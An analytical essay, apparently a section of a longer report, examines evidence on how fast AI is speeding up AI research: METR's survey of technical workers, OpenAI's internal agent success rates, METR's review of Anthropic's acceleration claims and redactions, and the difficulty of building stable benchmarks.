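Surveys avoid the problem of making people work without AI by asking them to imagine it. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates of 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the question. One of these questions asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement.

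The two gains differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher would probably not have bothered, because the dashboard isn't important to the project.

Suppose this researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 30 of them on the main project, where AI makes the work 1.2 times as fast. The other 10 hours go to side jobs that would have taken 84 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 84 = 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast. But if each of those 84 hours is worth only a quarter as much as an hour on the main project, the week's work is worth 36 + 21 = 57 hours, a gain of only 1.4 times.

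Value is more relevant than speed to the pace of AI research, and METR recommends that AI companies ask their staff about value instead of speed. But value is harder to estimate. METR tried to make its questions about value equivalent where it could, but the answers still differed noticeably.

Respondents put their value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. In March 2025, METR's first trial was under way, and AI was slowing experienced developers down. Both results could be true, since the survey covered different people and other kinds of work, but respondents may have made the same mistake as the developers in the trial. Those developers thought they were about 1.25 times as fast with AI when they were 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for an error of that size would reduce the survey's reported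 speed gain from 3 times to 2. Nobody knows whether people's judgment has since improved.

Other evidence also suggests exaggeration. METR's own employees, who know about the earlier overestimates, reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

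The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular multiplier. METR hopes to survey the same people each year, which could give better evidence of change, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect the trend in their estimates less than the estimates themselves.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

Company logs record how people use AI without requiring anyone to work without it or imagine doing so. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Where it could find evidence of the outcome, it also estimated whether the agent had succeeded. Between January and July, success rates generally rose for both short and long tasks. But researchers stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

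No person did the tasks, so their lengths are an AI's estimates, and an error of a factor of two moves a task into the next length group. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because open-ended work is the hardest to judge and agents tend to be worse at it.

OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a required success rate or a limit on human direction.

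In November, OpenAI released a second *Research acceleration* report with an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds.

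Results varied greatly by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) calls the second result a 75% failure rate in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, which is too harsh because the 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

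OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the improvement could come from stronger models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Suppose researchers delegated only the two kinds of work above, and success rates stayed at OpenAI's figures of 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grew from 30% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 41% to 57%, even though the agents had not improved.

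Conversely, if researchers respond to better agents by giving them harder tasks, the success rate may stay level while the agents improve at every kind of work. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time. This suggests that the rise from 23% to 46% may understate the improvement, though sorting tasks by length already corrects for part of the shift. OpenAI could test this by saving a sample of requests from March and giving them to October's agents.

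OpenAI's 46% success rate also covers only work that researchers chose to delegate, and they presumably kept back many tasks that they expected an agent to fail. The rate therefore probably overstates how much of a researcher's work an agent could do. In METR's trial, developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the trial probably understates AI's effect on a developer's work as a whole.

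Other records show that researchers rely heavily on agents. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to the Rundown AI. But running time only measures activity, so an agent that makes no progress all night adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They also said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed had come from people.

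A more convincing sign is that OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of their main technical support channels. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to match, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. This evidence doesn't depend on an AI judge or on people's estimates of their own speed, but it covers only one kind of work.

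### The gap between benchmarks and logs

Ramez Naam used the November figures, and similar data that Google published for Gemini 4 Argon, to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks are badly misleading. Naam compared the companies' data with METR-style horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from ECI scores matched to the companies' own models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimated horizon for the best models available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

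A horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. The horizons in the table come from fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
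| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is sensitive to small changes in the success rate. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the shorter tasks instead of 46%, the horizon would have been 26 minutes.

The table also helps explain Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. From March to October, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Growth at the 50% level is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest tests, but the difference is far smaller than Naam's ratios might suggest.

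The gap in levels remains large even at 50%. METR's latest tests suggest about 40 hours, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's logs.

Naam responds to three objections. The first is that the ECI may be the wrong index to extrapolate from. The conversion from ECI points to hours does come from weaker models, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At roughly 5 points per doubling, the ECI would have to overrate OpenAI's models by about 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

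The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best models can do. In partial support, nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, that the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models on the ECI roughly doubled in late 2025 and now exceeds OpenAI's. But Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra was only 5 points in early November, or about one doubling. The objection also does little to undermine the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's data with ECI scores for its own models. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing similar success rates, but it has instead reported the share of its research work that Claude leads under human supervision.

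The third objection, that some tasks in the logs are impossible, is the strongest. METR tries to use only tasks that a person can complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to make a bad idea work. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks were.

Even if only 15% of the tasks in each of OpenAI's length groups were impossible, the 80% horizon for the remaining tasks would be about 33 minutes instead of 16. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 77 minutes, which would remove much of the gap, but 30% seems high for requests from professional researchers.

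Human intervention also adds to the gap. A researcher might interrupt an agent because it has gone wrong, or because the researcher has changed the goal or forgotten to mention a file. Neither case counts as an unassisted success in OpenAI's headline figure. METR's tasks have fixed goals and complete instructions, so a model never needs someone to update the goal or supply missing information.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of a job they can leave to an agent unsupervised. But METR's tests measure success on well-defined tasks, while the logs measure how often agents finish, without help, whatever researchers ask for, so the gap doesn't show that the models are 33 times less capable than the tests indicate. AI may also be speeding up research despite a low unassisted success rate, because an agent that needs one correction during a six-hour task may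 still save the researcher most of a day.

Part of the gap between tests and logs probably reflects a real weakness on work whose results are hard to check. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. If models keep improving faster on tasks that are easy to check, the gap will widen, and extrapolations from tests will become less useful for predicting how much work people can delegate.

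### Revenue, prices and productivity

Revenue can't saturate either, and it shows what customers are willing to pay for. Todd estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. This is good evidence that AI has become useful to many people and companies, which a benchmark score alone can't show.

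Revenue is a poor measure of how fast models are improving because it depends on the number of customers, how much each one uses, and the price. If a company doubles its customers and each uses three times as much at half the price, its revenue triples even if its models stay the same.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development, its original market. Over the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. Better models and growing familiarity with the tool probably both contributed to this. Asking for a long task also doesn't mean that the agent completed it.

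Revenue also rises unevenly with capability. A small improvement can open a large market if it makes a model just reliable enough for a job that many companies need done, while a large improvement may bring in little money if a competitor offers the same thing for less. A billion dollars of revenue therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability, and growth in one can speed up while growth in the other slows.

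Prices have similar problems. OpenAI valued the median researcher's daily use of agents at more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, based on the list prices that outside customers pay. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says the value can rise because researchers are more active, because they switch to more expensive models, or because the models and their scaffolds behave differently. The roughly fourfold rise therefore doesn't mean that the agents became four times as capable. A fall in the price of a fixed level of performance would be more informative, but testers would need a benchmark to define that level.

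Another measure of AI's value is what people say they would give up to keep it. The median respondent in METR's survey would sacrifice 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, and the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Both sacrifices were hypothetical, and METR considers its own figure weak evidence, partly because employers, not employees, receive much of the benefit.

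Productivity statistics are closer to what matters for the economy because they compare output with the labour that went into it. But a faster programmer doesn't necessarily increase a company's output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and estimated AI's effects by comparing firms that adopted it at different times. Coding assistants and agents both made programmers more productive, but software output didn't rise as much.

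Code review was the bottleneck for agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Models could therefore become much better at writing code while output barely rose, until firms found a faster way to check the code. Output could then jump without any new model. National productivity figures combine thousands of such delays, so they are an even worse measure of whether AI improved faster this year than last.

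## Company accounts of progress and what outside evaluators could check

AI developers have evidence about their own progress that outsiders cannot collect. They test models months before release, know how much computing power each one needed, and have researchers who use the newest model every day. Much of what the public learns about this evidence is company testimony, meaning a developer's claims about its own models or progress that outsiders cannot check from public evidence.

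In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about how much AI speeds up the company's research. It reviewed them again that autumn, when it saw far more of the data behind them.

### The February report and its staff survey

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks it believed its models posed. One section argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Much of the evidence was unpublished. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

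METR found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because few people took part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research while people were still doing part of it.

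METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field since its release. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report.

Anthropic's other staff surveys have similar problems. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes Anthropic's tests of the model, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3, according to a post quoted in *wunan's Shortform*. A later survey put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the survey question was, how long people spent answering it, and what Anthropic's leaders themselves believed. The wording matters a lot,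 because the technical workers in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in value.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published a figure that doesn't depend on engineers' impressions of their own speed. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers each produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, and that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges.

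Kwa (2026) tried to work out what this means for research. The simplest model Kwa used is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use to describe output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be a half. If AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

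Researchers may have changed how they divide their time, but this barely changes the estimated uplift. If they now spend 17% of their time coding instead of 50%, they must be writing code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much in about a third of the time. They also have more time for everything else. A more general version of Kwa's model then gives an uplift of about 2.7.

It matters much more whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.8 lowers the uplift to 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might be nearly useless. In that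 case, the eightfold increase would shrink to 2.7-fold, and the uplift would be 1.6.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level, and code per person then rose to 8 times the old level in two quarters. This answers the objection about wordiness well, but it is weaker on useless code, because people will write more of that as it gets easier to produce. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5 times, and others at METR disagree with it.

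If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, AI progress speeds up by less than that, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress is researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power raised to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, researchers working 2.8 times as fast make progress 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace. Kwa thinks this may be why Anthropic could report in April that its overall progress was "well short of" doubling.

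### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August Anthropic published a second risk report, which covered February to July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), its main public claims were that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products and that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests were saturated.

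METR read a private version, which expressed less certainty than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said that AI had made research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

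The public wording was true of the central estimate of 1.97, but it would also have been true of an estimate of 1.2. At 1.2 times the old pace, a company makes about 14 months of progress in a year, compared with almost 24 months at 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, which seems right because no existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

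The number 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at doubled progress. According to the summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the baseline is the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives.

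METR published this review in November, almost three months after the August report. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR carried out the review as part of a larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used to train models, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

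Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this kind of arrangement "employee-like access". However, Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It worked from Anthropic's records of their scores.

Those scores go into the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. According to the online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect these benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so a model's AECI isn't comparable with its public ECI. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later line's slope by the earlier line's.

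METR did something similar, with October 2025 as the dividing point. It could also include models that Anthropic had never released, which it dated by when most employees got access to them. METR's results varied with the method:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
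| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A pace of 1.9 times the old one means that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in the last year. But the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 accounts only for errors in each model's score, not for METR's choice of models or its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR changed the assumption about difficulty, the result ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores can't be used to tell which of them is right. The public ECI has the same problem of unequal units.

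METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The estimates of Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, so 1.9 would be too high. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In that case, competitors' scores may have inflated the earlier trend, and 1.4 would be too low.

METR noted that Anthropic's internal tests are increasingly saturated. This matters most for the newest models, because their scores determine the slope of the later part of the trend.

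METR's overall judgment of "about twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought the figure was likely. The figure applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far it carries over to other work. The one-line summary at Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), left out these caveats and described Anthropic as developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

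### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not started to grow faster, which ruled out one possible cause of the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure.

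The interviews suggested how AI helps. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster pace. AI could not yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers reported "signs of life".

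Whether 80% is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold depends on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic used to progress at a rate of 1 and now progresses at a rate of 2. If AI supplies 80% of the increase, its rate without AI would be 1.2. Progress is then twice as fast as it used to be, but only 1.7 times as fast as it would be today without AI. Cotra, whose summary of the policy uses the historical baseline, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met a few days later, citing what it expected from future models.

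Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation and didn't see the unredacted report, also estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are methods that get more out of the same computing power, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each used to grow at a rate of 1, total growth was 2. For total growth to double to 4 while training compute still grows at 1, the multipliers have to grow at 3, three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

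Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If computing power and labour matter equally, the growth in multipliers rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. They would also use up the easy ideas sooner, which would raise the figure further. Cotra estimates about 10 times, with wide uncertainty.

The required uplift of 10 is close to what Anthropic employees reported in informal emoji polls on Slack, where they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and Greenblatt's simpler formula requires an uplift of only 3.5 for the same doubling. Because the required uplift can be 3.5 or 10 depending on the formula, agreement with a poll result of 12 is weak evidence.

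### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's findings did depend on it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important gaps in a table, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement in methods rather than computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

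Readers get some important conclusions without the reasoning behind them. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit are also missing.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

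Anthropic's concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of why one company is speeding up could help others do the same. But redacting those details also suits Anthropic commercially, and readers can't tell which redactions serve safety and which only protect the company's lead. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal.

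Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report. Mowshowitz also reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published AECI results. That may be true, but METR warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

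Companies don't always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But that report is about whether agents might escape their developers' control, which a company can discuss without revealing how it improves its models.

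### METR's independence

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the change didn't suppress a finding, but it showed that Anthropic could decide what METR examined.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

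In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

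METR's record partly answers this criticism. In May it told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, and in November it disputed the wording of the company's August report. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR could not require the compute check after Anthropic dropped it.

### Disputes over the chart

METR was able to publish a chart of AECI scores, which lets outsiders try other explanations. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw it with different trend lines. One version has a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models than Opus, and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Assuming that researchers needed ten weeks to learn to use Mythos well raises that ratio to 1.69. dprkay thinks a jump with a smaller change of slope fits the data quite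 well.

A one-time jump and a steeper line can be very hard to tell apart over a single year. METR's later line rises by about 29 points a year, which puts the earlier rate at about 15. At 1.63 times that earlier rate, Anthropic's models would gain about 24 points in a year, and a one-time jump of 5 points would bring the total to the same 29. The difference would show only in the second year, when the gain would be another 29 points on the steeper line but 24 if there had been a jump.

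Mowshowitz replies that the unreleased models make it impossible to defend the idea of a jump with no change of slope. With only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was such a jump. The unreleased models raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. dprkay accepts that METR has ruled out a jump alone. But two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that each pair is a single model at different stages of training. If so, they add less independent evidence than the number of points on the chart suggests.

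dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice the old rate but spent much of 2026 at about 1.5 times. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could also be noise.

nostalgebraist raises a different objection, accepting the acceleration but disputing its cause. OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why that shouldn't be the same improvement in training arriving later. If AI were now also speeding up research, one might expect the pace of progress in the industry's leading models to have doubled twice, to about four times the original, but it hasn't.

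METR's own results partly support this. METR attributed a large role to factors other than AI in late 2025, and its figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included, as one would expect if Anthropic had been catching up. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about what is sustaining the pace now. METR credits AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons, so nostalgebraist cannot answer them.

### Who could check what

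The conclusions differ greatly in how far anyone outside Anthropic could check them:

| Conclusion | Could a reader check it? | Could METR? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models have improved faster since late 2025 | Yes, roughly, on Epoch's public index | Yes |
| AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast | Only the trend lines, not the scores | It saw the scores but did not run the tests |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | No | Yes, from Anthropic's data |
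| The August report understated Anthropic's private estimate | No, only through METR's account | Yes, by reading both versions |
| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | No | No, it made a guess |
| AI makes Anthropic's staff 12 times as fast | No | No, it had only their votes |
| How Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities | No | No, Anthropic dropped the check |

More access would have settled the last of these, and fewer redactions would let readers judge METR's guess of 80% for themselves. But METR saw the redacted evidence and still could only guess at AI's share, because nobody has measured how fast Anthropic would progress without AI. To measure that, Anthropic would have to make some teams work without AI for months and compare their results with those of the other teams. The open-source developers in METR's second trial often refused to give up AI, and a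 company trying to stay ahead of its competitors would have a much stronger reason to refuse.

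## What a stable reference set would need

To measure how fast AI is improving, testers need something that stays the same while the models change. They can keep the same tasks, the same human results, or the same older models, rerun on new tasks. They can also let all of these change and keep only the procedure for drawing new tasks. All four drift over time, for different reasons.

### Tasks, people, old models and procedures

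Keeping the same tasks gives the most direct comparison, but answers leak, even if nobody knows them at the start. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open conjectures, and once somebody settles one, the proof may end up in the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping settled conjectures and comparing all models on the rest. But the first to go will be those AI can settle. GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68 across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including some with larger budgets. Without those five, Astra and the four models it beat all score zero.

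Many problems can also be solved at once. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 open problems in the batch, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI gave the model. The results include full or partial solutions to 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rated the most important in mathematics. A test built from those 500 could have lost 18% of its problems in a day.

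Human results don't change once testers have recorded them, but they apply only to the tasks people did. For new tasks, testers must recruit new people, who by now usually work with AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at AI research, barred 24 experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Such rules will put off more and more people, as METR found in its second trial with developers. If people who are used to AI have become slower without it, they will take longer on new tasks, and models will seem to have improved. If testers allow AI, the human baseline will rise along with the models it is supposed to measure.

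Testers can run an older model on new tasks to see how much harder they are than the old ones. But a closed model is available only as long as its developer keeps it in service. Testers can keep an open-weight model for good, because anyone can download it, but it may be too weak. If it scores zero on both sets of tasks, testers can't tell which set is harder. In the October round of First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, every answer from the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors.

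First Proof keeps its procedure constant and replaces the problems. According to its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), mathematicians submit problems they have solved but not published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. The organisers select ten, and about 30 referees grade the anonymised answers. Between the second and third batches, OpenAI's model went from 5 correct answers to 7, and ProofCouncil, a scaffold that combines several models, went from 7 to 9.

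Each of these gains is only about one standard error. First Proof would need about 45 problems per batch to show that a rise from 50% to 70% wasn't luck. The third batch also changed the procedure by introducing negative marks for wrong answers, and its problems may have been easier than the second batch's. Running the previous batch's models on the new problems would show how much of the gain came from easier problems. The pool of problems will also change as mathematicians hand more work to AI, and the problems they still solve themselves may become harder or less typical.

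### How statistical offices link price indices

Statistical offices have a similar problem measuring consumer prices, because the goods on sale keep changing. When a new phone replaces an old one, the office can't treat the whole price difference as inflation. If both phones are on sale in the same month, it can record both prices and treat the gap as a difference in quality. The index follows the old phone up to that month and the new phone afterwards. An AI tester can link an old test to a new one in the same way, by giving both to the same model.

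A series of links can go wrong even if every price is correct. Suppose bread and milk each cost $1 in January. Bread rises to $2 in February and falls back to $1 in March, while milk stays at $1. The office averages the two price ratios each month and multiplies the monthly results:

- February: (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5
- March: (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
- Linked index for March: 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125

The index shows 12.5% inflation since January, although both prices are back where they started. This error is called chain drift. Comparing March directly with January reveals it, and using geometric averages instead of ordinary ones removes it in this example.

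Errors in the links between AI tests add up if they tend to go in the same direction. Suppose developers have trained their models on material resembling the old test, which raises scores on it by 0.5 units of log-odds, and nobody has yet trained for the new test. A reference model that takes both will do worse on the new test partly because it hasn't been trained for it, so testers will overestimate the new test's difficulty by 0.5 units. If this happens at each of four replacements, the newest models will appear 2 units further ahead of the earliest ones than they really are, which is the difference between a score of 50% and one of 88%.

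Price statisticians rarely have this problem. A baker has little reason to cut the price of a loaf because it is in the index, but a good test score helps an AI developer sell its model. A better averaging formula can't remove this kind of drift. Testers could look for it by giving an early model the newest test, as the office compares March with January, but the early model would probably score close to zero. Each version of the test therefore needs some tasks easy enough for much older models.

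### What the set would have to include

The tasks have to stay hidden, which takes more than leaving them unpublished. Running a test on a closed model sends the questions to the developer's servers, so testers need an agreement that the developer won't keep them. Even then, the developer might buy training tasks that happen to look like the hidden test, as Greg Burnham points out in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast with two of Epoch AI's benchmark builders.

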